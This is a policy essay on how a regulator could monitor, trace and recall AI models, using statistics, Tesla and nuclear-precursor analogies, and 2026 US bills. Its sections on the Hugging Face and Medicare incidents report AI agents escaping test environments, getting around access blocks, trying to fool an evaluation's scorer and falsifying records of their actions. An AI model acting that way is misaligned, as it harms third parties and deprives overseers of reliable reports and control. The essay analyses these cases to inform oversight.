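Developers of hosted models have the best data. They know how many conversations each version handled, which ones triggered a filter, and which accounts they closed. If a tester finds a way around a safeguard, the developer may be able to search its logs for everyone else who used the same trick. But in 2024, major developers scored an average of 15% for disclosing how people used their models and with what effects, the lowest average for any area in a transparency index cited by Bommasani and colleagues.

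An authority could ask for a quarterly report with the number of conversations for each version, complaints by subject, confirmed failures, and cases where monitors caught serious misuse. It could then see that one version had a failure rate five times as high as the last without reading anyone's conversations.

Even perfect logs would leave gaps, though. A developer can see that a user asked about poisons but usually can't see what the user did next. Some business customers don't let the developer keep their conversations, and privacy law limits how long it can store the rest. The developer of an open-weight model receives no logs from people who run their own copies.

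Tesla's cars show how easily a company can miss failures in a connected product. NHTSA found that Tesla largely learned about crashes in which a device such as an airbag had fired, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of police-reported crashes. The car also needed a working antenna and a mobile signal to send Tesla the data. Tesla's records therefore couldn't provide a reliable crash rate for Autopilot, the driver-assistance system NHTSA was investigating.

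Developers can lose evidence as well as miss it. In the preamble to the European code, signatories accept that information about an incident is often scattered and may be overwritten before they learn of the incident. They conclude that developers must record relevant information before an incident occurs. The code also requires them to keep their documentation of an incident for at least five years.

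### What very heavy use can reveal

Suppose a chatbot holds 2.5 billion conversations a day and fails badly in one of every 100 million. That comes to 25 such failures a day.

If the authority could count every failure, it would notice a change quickly. Counts of rare, independent events usually vary by about the square root of their average (one standard deviation), so a count averaging 25 a day would usually vary by about 5. If an update doubled the rate, the count would rise to around 50, five standard deviations above normal, and the authority would have strong evidence of a problem within a day.

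Detecting the change would take longer if the authority had to rely on complaints. If users reported one failure in 100, it would receive one report every four days before the update and one every two days afterwards. After 36 days it would expect 9 reports at the old rate and 18 at the new one, a difference of three standard deviations. That is still fast by the standards of vehicle recalls. But the authority would have to check that users hadn't become more likely to report failures, since a television documentary that made them twice as likely to complain would also double the count.

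The developer could try to count the failures itself by running an automated detector over all the conversations. Suppose the detector catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags only one in 100,000 ordinary conversations. Heavy use makes even rare failures happen often, but it also produces so many ordinary conversations that the detector would flag 25,000 harmless ones a day along with about 22 real failures. Staff who read 1,000 flagged conversations a day would find about one real failure.

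Reviewing reports is manageable when a failure leaves clear evidence, such as a forbidden chemical formula or a deleted database. It is much harder when the reviewer has to judge whether a chatbot's sympathy helped a user or encouraged a delusion.

### Rare catastrophes

Heavy use doesn't help an authority measure the risk of something that has never happened. Assume that AI models have the same chance p of causing a catastrophe every year. The chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly treat a value of p as ruled out, at 95% confidence, if it would have made the clean record less than 5% likely. For long records, this rules out values above roughly

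p = 3 ÷ n.

Thirty years without a catastrophe would therefore rule out a yearly chance much above 10%. The authority would have to wait 300 years to rule out a chance of 1%. The approximation is too crude for a period of three years, where the exact bound is 63%. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 63% every year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in three years.

The real chance may be close to zero, since these bounds are not estimates of it. A clean record is some evidence that the chance is that low, but an authority can't use the record to distinguish a risk of one in 100 from one in 100,000. That difference matters a great deal when it is deciding whether to restrict a model.

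Billions of harmless conversations show that a typical conversation is safe, but they are weaker evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely. A catastrophe would probably depend on unusual circumstances, such as a person with both the will and the laboratory to make a weapon, and the authority does not know how many of the conversations involved such circumstances.

Combining the experience of several companies doesn't help much either. Ten similar developers would build up a record ten times as fast, so 30 years without a catastrophe could rule out a 1% yearly chance for each company. But if each company did have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the world would face a chance of nearly 10% every year during that time. The calculation also assumes that the models stay the same, and a clean record for last year's model may be weak evidence about the safety of a more capable one.

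### Small increases in common harms

When a harm is common even without AI, an increase caused by AI can be hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, and 1,400 of them would normally die by suicide in a year, which is close to the US rate. If the chatbot raised the risk by 5%, it would cause 70 extra deaths, many more than result from most vehicle defects that lead to a recall. The yearly number of deaths would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 37, so the increase would be only 1.9 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a rise that large about once in 30 years for one product, and more often if the authority were watching dozens of products and causes of death.

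That assumes somebody has matched every death to a list of the chatbot's users. Coroners don't normally ask which chatbot a person used, and the developer usually doesn't find out that a user has died.

More users would solve the problem of chance but not the other difficulties. With 100 million users, a 5% increase would mean 700 extra deaths, almost six standard deviations above the expected number. However, people who confide in a chatbot may be lonelier or more ill than the general population. If their risk was already 5% higher when they started, the authority would see the same 700 extra deaths even if the chatbot had caused none of them. The authority could also miss a harmful chatbot because its users were younger or richer than average.

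A better method would be to give a new version to a randomly chosen group of users and compare them with users who still have the old one. Developers already compare versions this way to see which people prefer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% rise in suicides, the authority would need about 46 million people in each group for a year, and only the most popular chatbots have enough users for that. The authority would also have to justify continuing the experiment once it suspected that one version was killing people.

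The developer could measure something more common, such as the signs of possible suicidal planning or intent that OpenAI estimated in 0.15% of users each week. A comparison with about 4.3 million people in each group could detect a 5% rise in that figure within a week. But a change in the figure could be misleading, because people might talk more about suicidal thoughts they already had if a version responds more kindly, and less if it responds more coldly.

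For diffuse harms, then, waiting for complaints to accumulate is unlikely to work even if the harm is large. The authority would need to commission studies and have the power to make developers cooperate with them. Bommasani and colleagues similarly describe incident reporting as a complement to randomised trials and large studies, not a substitute.

### Finishing an investigation while the model is still in use

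NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after cars using the system repeatedly crashed into stationary emergency vehicles. The agency moved to an engineering analysis in June 2022. In December 2023, Tesla agreed to recall about two million cars, although it disagreed with the agency's analysis. The remedy was a software update that added warnings and checks to keep drivers attentive.

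In April 2024, NHTSA closed the investigation. It had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused the system in a foreseeable way. It immediately opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because updated cars were still crashing and drivers could easily reverse part of the remedy. That inquiry was still open in October 2025, more than four years after the first investigation began.

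NHTSA spent the 28 months before the Tesla recall collecting crash data, testing cars and arguing about what the evidence meant. Almost none of that time was needed to get cars into garages, because Tesla could send its update over the internet. A hosted AI model would be just as easy to update, and the authority could take just as long to prove that it needed updating.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and scheduled it to leave ChatGPT within six months. An investigation as long as the one before the Autopilot recall would outlast four such models in succession. NHTSA's normal timetable of more than a year would be too slow even if everyone kept to it. A short life also means less data. In the example of 10 million chatbot users, there would be 35 extra deaths in half a year instead of 70 in a full year, and the increase would shrink from 1.9 standard deviations to 1.3.

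A model's short life has some safety benefits. When a developer retires a hosted model, it removes that model's flaws from use, at least if it also withdraws the model from business customers, who sometimes keep access for longer. A defective car, by contrast, can stay on the road for 15 years, so a recall that comes three years late still protects people for the other twelve. But the next version of a model may have the same flaw, and the developer may argue that the investigation concerns a product that no longer exists.

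The authority can answer that argument by investigating the failure instead of the version. GM's wheel case covered trucks from six model years because the same kind of wheel kept breaking. Successive AI models from one company often share training data, methods and safeguards, so a tendency such as reinforcing delusions could easily persist from one model to the next. The authority could open a case on that tendency and keep it open through several releases.

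The authority could then also add up the reports across versions. Suppose each version of a chatbot would normally prompt two reports of some failure while in use, and four versions in a row prompt five each. A single version would prompt five or more by chance about once in 19 times, so none of the four looks very suspicious by itself. But together they have prompted 20 reports where the authority expected eight, and a total that high would occur by chance about once in 4,000 times.

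Adding up failures across versions can be unfair to a developer that has fixed the problem, since old failures would keep the total high. The authority should also assess the latest version separately, and give it credit if it passes a test that earlier versions failed. If only one version had the flaw, as with GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, there are no failures from other versions to add. No authority could have finished an investigation in the five days before OpenAI withdrew that update.

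Even then, the authority could investigate the developer. It could ask how the fault got past the company's checks and whether the company has since changed how it decides on releases. The answers would matter as much for the next model as for the last one. Investigators would also want to reproduce the failure, which requires the retired model as well as the paperwork. A recall statute should therefore require developers to keep a working copy of each major version and its safeguards for several years after users have moved to another.

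## Tracing a harm to a model and its developer

A stored copy of an old model helps investigators only if they know whose model to examine. In *Wheels*, the government didn't have to explain why the wheels broke, but nobody doubted that GM had fitted them. When software breaks into a company's computers, the company may not know which developer's model did it, or whether a model did it.

### Two questions about cause

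Lawyers in cases about toxic chemicals distinguish between general causation (the product can cause a certain kind of harm) and specific causation (it caused the particular harm in dispute).

Suppose studies prove that a chatbot raises yearly suicides among its 10 million users from 1,400 to 1,470, as in the earlier example. That establishes general causation. But a family that knows only that a relative who died by suicide used the chatbot can show just a 4.8% chance (70 ÷ 1,470) that his death was one of the extra 70. Civil courts generally require a probability above 50%, and statistics alone can meet that standard only if a product more than doubles the risk. The family would need evidence about him, such as conversations in which the chatbot encouraged his suicide.

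A recall authority can often rely on general causation alone. If a chatbot causes about 70 deaths a year, the authority can order a correction without knowing which deaths it caused. When several products share a flaw, the authority can order every maker to fix it, even if nobody knows which product did the damage. Courts have had to improvise in such cases. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy couldn't tell which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court let them sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug, with each company paying in proportion to its sales.

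Specific causation matters more when the evidence is a single serious incident. By July 2026, it was already clear that AI agents could break into computers, but an authority would have needed to know whose agents were doing it before it could order someone to stop them.

Tracing a harm to a model and its developer can be very difficult. An attack may involve several models and tools from different companies. A person may also have contributed to the harm, and investigators can't tell from a record of what a chatbot told a gunman what he would have done without it. Someone using a private copy of an open-weight model may leave no record at all. If the model is hosted, the developer that holds the logs may have the most to lose if they are disclosed.

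### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other companies, announced on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system that had carried out thousands of actions over a weekend. The company had detected the intrusion through its own monitoring and recovered a log of more than 17,000 events. But it didn't know which model had powered the agents, or even whether it was hosted or open-weight, so nobody could yet say whether a recall was possible.

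The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an alert on 19 July led its staff to agents that were tampering with its own research network. The staff saw no connection with Hugging Face at first. On 20 July they found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the storage account that held the agents' files.

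The two companies therefore made the link by comparing records, nine days after the main attack began and four days after Hugging Face announced it. They were also lucky, because the activity behind the alert of 19 July had played no part in the attack, and OpenAI might have taken longer to suspect the agents if they had left its network alone.

A recall authority could have learned a good deal from Hugging Face, but most of what it would want to know was in OpenAI's records. Hugging Face's later reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covered about 17,600 actions. The company rebuilt them from logs on an outside service that the agents had used and matched them with its own logs.

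| Question | Evidence from Hugging Face | What OpenAI's records added |
|---|---|---|
| When did the break-in happen, and what did the intruder reach? | Good | Earlier steps inside OpenAI |
| Was the intruder an AI system? | Good | Confirmation |
| Whose system was it? | A strong lead | Confirmation |
| Which model was it? | None | Mostly an unreleased research model |
| Which safeguards were on? | None | Reduced safeguards, for a test |
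| Why did the agents do it? | Little | Their written reasoning |

The server name would have led the authority to OpenAI but wouldn't have proved that OpenAI's agents were responsible. A different attacker could have broken into OpenAI's server and operated from it, much as these agents operated through other companies' services.

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine what its agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the six days they spent at OpenAI's offices in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They attributed about 95% of the agents in the attack to the research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

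Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their cybersecurity test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts, such as one in Fortune (2026), had said the agents were searching Hugging Face for answers to the test. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into in the way the rules require, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. This matters for the remedy because hiding the answers better wouldn't have removed the cause of the attack.

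OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could study, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators couldn't query the research model or search OpenAI's systems directly, and they had agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions the agents had falsified. The falsified actions that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. Because there was too much to read, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and they admit that a model involved in the attack might have misled them.

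Even a complete record would show that several companies contributed to the harm. The agents got out through unknown flaws in a software package developed by another company, JFrog, then used login credentials that people had left exposed online and weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems. If any one of these had been missing, the attack might have failed. A court dividing up damages would have to weigh them all, but a recall authority has the simpler task of identifying which companies can prevent a repeat. OpenAI could switch off the agents and JFrog could repair its software, so the authority could have asked both to act.

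### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, about three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. The portal held aggregate figures, not patients' records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI discovered the intrusion in a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion.

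Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI's security team searched "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 55 days after it happened. The company then took at least another 29 days to write to the government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI says it spent that time "validating and investigating the facts".

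Some checking was reasonable, but Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, confirmed the weakness within five days of OpenAI's email, including a weekend. OpenAI's description and access to its own server helped the agency, but it lost almost 36 hours because OpenAI had written to a public inbox for security tips and nobody noticed the email.

An outside authority couldn't have established anything alone, because no victim had complained. The portal had blocked some of the agent's requests before the agent found a way around the blocks, so the government may have had signs of trouble. But it didn't spot them, and *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government's investigation will examine why. Even an official who noticed the signs would probably have seen only an unknown intruder.

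The 84 days may well understate how long such cases usually take to trace, because any average leaves out incidents that nobody has traced. Both of these incidents are known because OpenAI eventually identified its own agents and admitted it.

### A developer that watched its customers

Anthropic had a much easier task in 2025. That November, it reported that attackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. It had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and closing accounts. By its estimate, the model did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made the main decisions.

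Anthropic knew which model was responsible because it started with accounts on its own service and followed their activity to the victims. Hugging Face had to work backwards from the damage. Anthropic found it harder to identify the customers behind the accounts, but concluded with high confidence that they were a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

Outsiders could not verify much of this, because Anthropic's public report omitted the technical traces that other security teams would need. Anthropic presented the campaign as misuse of its model, but an authority might conclude from the same logs that the company should have repaired a weak safeguard.

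### Keeping logs and searching them

In both 2026 cases, OpenAI already had records from which it could identify its agents but hadn't searched them for the right thing, so a duty to keep logs would have done little to speed up either case. A duty to search logs promptly when a victim reports an attack by an unknown AI system would be more useful. If OpenAI had checked its agents' outside traffic for contact with Hugging Face on 17 July, instead of asking only about its own data, it might have made the link three days earlier.

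That wouldn't have helped with Medicare, where there was no report to prompt a search. The developer would have had to monitor its agents while they worked. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, but it had turned some of them off to measure the models' full abilities. A developer can let a model attempt an attack inside a test and still run a separate monitor for contact with the outside world. A working monitor might have caught the Medicare intrusion within hours, rather than weeks later in a review.

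A deadline for telling victims would have shortened the rest of the delay. If OpenAI had been given five days from 12 August, the period the European code allows for serious cybersecurity breaches, Australia would have heard at least 24 days sooner. The deadline would also have to cover less serious intrusions, since the Medicare case might not count as serious.

Developers should also keep the authoritative copy of their logs where agents can't reach it, because some agents tried to falsify records inside their own workspaces. The logs should include the model version, the safeguards in force and the time of every action. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct those times themselves.

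Logging duties mostly fail for open-weight models, because a criminal who runs a private copy can switch logging off. The victim and any outside services the attacker used may still have records that show what happened and perhaps where the attack came from, but these would seldom prove which model was running.

### Identifiers for agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposes that AI agents carry identifiers. A website, for example, could then see that a visitor was an agent and which company to contact about it. The developer could sign the identifier cryptographically so that an attacker couldn't easily put the blame on somebody else.

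An identifier might have helped in the Medicare case. The agent first approached the portal as an ordinary visitor looking for statistics, so the server could have recorded OpenAI's name before the intrusion. Officials would then have known which company to contact once they found the intrusion, though the record wouldn't have alerted them to it.

An identifier would have been much less reliable at Hugging Face, because the agents worked through other people's accounts and services, which could have removed it. Identifiers work best for agents that stay within their instructions, but an authority most needs to trace the ones that don't. Anyone running an open-weight model can also leave the identifier out. Websites could refuse unidentified agents only if they could distinguish those agents from people.

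### An independent investigation board

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. It can demand evidence but can't punish anyone, and Congress bars people who sue for damages from using the board's reports as evidence. Those limits make it easier for companies and staff to be frank about their mistakes.

A similar board for AI could have taken Hugging Face's evidence on 16 July, sent it confidentially to every major developer, and ordered each to search for a match. This might have saved a few days, about as many as a direct duty on developers to search would have saved. The board couldn't have sped up the Medicare case until someone knew about it.

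A board with legal powers would have been most useful after the companies had made the link. It could have chosen its own dates, questioned staff under oath and investigated how training had produced the behaviour, without letting OpenAI decide what to withhold. METR has called for independent investigations that cover these causes, and accepts that a full one could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. An authority shouldn't wait that long to stop a dangerous agent, but it may need the results to judge whether a proposed repair will work.

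The board would also need capable AI models of its own. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used an open-weight model instead. If an open-weight model carried out an attack, the board could collect evidence from victims and internet companies and test whether a suspected model behaves the same way. That might establish general causation, but thousands of people could have run the same model.

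### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the law select developers by company features, such as spending on AI research, instead of by the computing power used to train a particular model. The rules could then cover the company's conduct as a whole, including how it uses models it never releases.

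Entity-based rules fit the 2026 incidents well. Both involved agents that OpenAI was using internally, and the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for the public. Under these rules, an authority wouldn't have to work out how much each model had contributed before acting. Once it had traced the attack to OpenAI, it could order the company to secure the test environment that both models had used.

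Entity-based rules could require the monitoring and prompt notification that would have made the largest difference in the Medicare case, though they don't trace a harm to a company. They could also make a named executive responsible for acting on alerts. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response to the Hugging Face attack.

The rules can bind a large developer before it publishes a model's weights, but they can't make it trace what other people do with their copies afterwards. Someone who removes the safeguards from a published model may spend only a few thousand dollars, far too little to count as a frontier company, and may live outside the authority's jurisdiction.

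## Acting on precursors and near misses before harm occurs

A regulator could act on events that signal danger, which is a middle course between waiting for harm and requiring approval before release. The attack on Hugging Face was a clear warning, but an authority that waits for injuries would have had nothing to act on. Requiring approval before release might not have prevented the attack, because the attack mostly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

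A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. A precursor is anything that makes serious harm more likely, whether or not something has gone wrong yet. If a tester finds that a model can write a self-spreading computer virus, that ability is a precursor even though there has been no near miss. Precursors are much more common than catastrophes, so an authority can learn about the risk from them much sooner.

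### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early, hit a mountain and killed all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's.

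The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then asked pilots to report their mistakes, but many distrusted the scheme because the FAA could also suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA, which can't punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove identifying details and send out alerts about hazards. The FAA normally waives the penalty for a pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. Because the reports are voluntary, nobody can use them to measure how often a mistake happens, but one good account of a confusing instruction can be enough to get it rewritten.

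AI companies could have used a similar channel in 2026. On 30 July, two weeks after Hugging Face announced the attack, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations, in incidents dating back to April, during cybersecurity tests that the company had misconfigured. Anadolu Agency reported that one of them, Mythos 5, produced a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Models from Meta and Google also entered real organisations during tests. If Anthropic had noticed the first break-in at once and told its competitors, OpenAI might have checked its own test environment before July.

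### Calculating how close a reactor came to disaster

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) Accident Sequence Precursor program goes further and calculates the chance that an event would have ended in core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) dates the program to the summer of 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. A review committee had recommended this kind of analysis the year before.

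Nuclear plants must report certain failures to the NRC. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a national laboratory screens the reports and discards about 85% of them. Analysts examine the rest, and when a report needs a detailed analysis, they adjust a computer model of that plant to match what happened and calculate the probability of core damage.

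The calculation depends on which safeguards still stood between the event and an accident. Imagine that a storm cuts a plant off from the grid while one of its two emergency generators is under repair. The core overheats only if the second generator fails (a chance of 1 in 50), a steam-driven pump fails (1 in 40) and the crew can't restore power in time (1 in 5). If these invented chances are independent, the probability of core damage is

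1/50 × 1/40 × 1/5 = 1 in 10,000.

If the other generator had been available, with the same chance of failing, the probability of core damage would have been 1 in 500,000. The core survives the storm in both cases, but core damage was 50 times as likely without that generator. If a part is broken for months and nothing else goes wrong, the analysts instead calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

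The NRC calls an event a precursor if the estimated probability of core damage is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. It reports significant precursors to Congress. The lower threshold can be higher for events that shut down the reactor, because the NRC excludes those less dangerous than a permanent loss of the plant's normal cooling. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 had a core damage probability of six in a million, but it didn't count as a precursor because the plant's threshold for such events was 18 in a million.

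In 2024 the program reviewed 165 reports and identified ten precursors, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). One of the ten came from an inspection finding for which the plant had filed no report. The program's ten-year total was 74, its lowest ever, and two of those precursors accounted for about 65% of the combined risk. The latest significant precursor on the NRC's 2024 list dates from 2002, when the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had a corroded reactor lid and several faults in its emergency cooling. The NRC put the probability of core damage at six in 1,000.

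Some near misses came much closer to being accidents. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled a lot of safety equipment, but the core survived. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the NRC later estimated a 39% chance of core damage if another fire disabled as much. Regulators who only counted accidents would have recorded Browns Ferry as a success.

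The program analyses everything that was wrong at the time, whether or not anybody was at fault. Its analysis is slow, but the NRC makes a separate, rougher assessment within several days of an event to decide how thoroughly to inspect the plant. An AI authority would need a quick assessment too, because an agent that has escaped once could escape again the next day.

### Doing the same calculation for AI

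Suppose an AI authority learns of twelve near misses in a year and judges that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in mass harm. The expected number of disasters is

12 × 0.001 = 0.012,

or a chance of about 1.2% a year. The authority would have reached this estimate after one year, instead of waiting centuries for a clean record to tell it as much.

However, the estimate is only as good as the 1 in 1,000. If the authority is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the yearly chance could be anywhere from 0.12% to 12%. (Adding probabilities overstates the total when they are large, and the exact upper figure is 11.4%.)

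An error of that size can change the decision. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion, and the authority could halve the risk by making every developer isolate its tests better, at a total cost of $500 million a year. If the annual chance of a disaster were 1.2%, the order would prevent $600 million of harm a year on average, slightly more than it costs. At 0.12% it would prevent only $60 million, and at 12% about $6 billion.

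Nuclear engineers can defend their estimates of accident risk because they know what has to fail before a core overheats. Plants regularly test their pumps, valves and generators, so analysts have failure rates to work with, and a plant changes little over decades. Even so, most of the NRC's plant models leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant, and analysts have to judge those risks separately.

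An AI authority has no agreed list of steps between a break-in and mass harm, and no reliable failure rates for most safeguards. It also can't just multiply the chances of each safeguard failing, because a trick that gets past one may get past the next for the same reason. Unlike a broken pump, an agent that meets an obstacle may try to get around it, as the one in the Medicare portal did. The developer might also replace a model before anyone has measured how often its safeguards fail.

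Until better estimates are available, the authority could rank events without assigning probabilities, based on which safeguards failed, which held, and whether a safeguard or luck ended the event. An event would rank low if a monitor switched the agent off within a minute, and high if the agent opened non-public files and went unnoticed for weeks, even if the files were harmless.

A rough ranking would still be useful because a few events probably account for most of the risk, as in the NRC's figures. If eleven of the twelve near misses each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in disaster and the twelfth had a 1 in 100 chance, the twelfth would account for 90% of the total risk, and the authority's main job would be to recognise it.

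### How many false alarms to accept

Most precursors do not lead to harm. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in disaster, an authority that suspends a model after every precursor will seem to have overreacted about 999 times out of 1,000.

This can still be good policy. If suspending a model costs C and would prevent a disaster that costs H, the suspension is worthwhile whenever the probability of the disaster is above C ÷ H. A week's suspension of a model that brings in $200 million of benefits a month costs about $50 million. For a $100 billion disaster, the break-even probability is 1 in 2,000, so a 1 in 1,000 chance would justify the suspension. Withdrawing the same model for a year would cost $2.4 billion, so the probability would have to be above 2.4%.

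The calculation assumes that the suspension works and does no harm beyond the lost benefits. A hospital that relied on the model might have to cancel treatment, for example. Repeated false alarms would also make people less likely to take the authority's next warning seriously.

The amount of evidence the authority needs should therefore depend on what it wants to do. It should need very little to ask for logs, warn other developers or require closer monitoring, and much more to withdraw a model. The NRC can use a threshold as low as one in a million partly because crossing it leads to an analysis, not an automatic shutdown.

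### What American lawmakers have considered

The US government has already restricted frontier models as a precaution, but it had to use export-control law, which was not designed for AI. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before foreign nationals could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export-control law unprecedented. Anthropic had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Two bills, and a draft bill from Anthropic, would create powers specifically for AI.

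The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to restrict or shut down an AI system after a "covered incident". There are four kinds:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario
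- it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.

Only the last kind of incident requires harm, so the bill largely covers precursors. An order must be proportionate to the incident, and the bill's suggested measures range from slowing a system down to switching it off. A developer could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but would have to obey it in the meantime.

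The bill's emergency-order power is narrower than its sponsors suggest. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, describes the bill as covering a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". But under the bill's text, the Secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining that an incident has occurred, so a test showing that a model could cause a catastrophe wouldn't be enough.

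The concealment trigger, by contrast, is very broad. If a company's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and hide something from a monitor in one task in a million, the company has ten covered incidents a day. Most might involve an agent leaving a failed step out of its log. The bill relies on the Secretary to ignore the trivial ones, and would work better if it covered only serious or repeated concealment.

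The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, sets different conditions for requiring a report and for issuing an order. Trahan's office (2026) lists much the same reportable incidents as the state laws, including a model deceiving its developer. But a developer would have to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model only if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to BillTrack50, this power would cover development as well as deployment, so it could apply to a model that a company uses only internally. The bill defines catastrophic risk by the same casualty and damage figures as California's law, according to PolicyRisk. It defines "imminent" only as "present or impending" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

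Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico reported on in October 2026, uses similar figures but gives the final decision to a judge. To halt a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington that it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the department. No other federal agency could halt a model.

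A court hearing would protect developers from a politically motivated order, a reasonable concern for a company that the Pentagon banned in February. But a hearing would take time, and the government might have to prove that a disaster was imminent while the developer still held most of the evidence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports.

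Anthropic had described a broader power in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* quotes Anthropic's framework as covering models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", with no mention of imminence. Quartz (2026) lists four kinds of danger in that framework, including AI that speeds up AI development. The October reports mention only the other three, although Anthropic says the draft represents the framework's proposals.

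None of these proposals was law by the start of December 2026. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted a vote before the congressional term ended in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Without a vote by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to widen incident reporting and might go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, so her version may matter more than the original.

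### Thresholds of harm without thresholds of probability

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that under the draft the government couldn't act against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. It also points out that fraud isn't among the three kinds of risk the draft covers. The objection is strong if the draft would be the government's main power over AI, but weaker if another authority can order repairs for smaller harms. But the draft would forbid other federal agencies from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use, so it would at least restrict what a separate recall authority could do.

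The figures are hard to justify, because nobody has shown that danger changes in kind at any of them. Lieu and Moran chose 10 deaths or $100 million, while Anthropic and the FRONTIER Act use 50 casualties or $1 billion, as California did. According to Fortune (2026), an Illinois bill that OpenAI supported used 100 casualties or $1 billion for the opposite purpose, to protect developers from liability for harm above that level.

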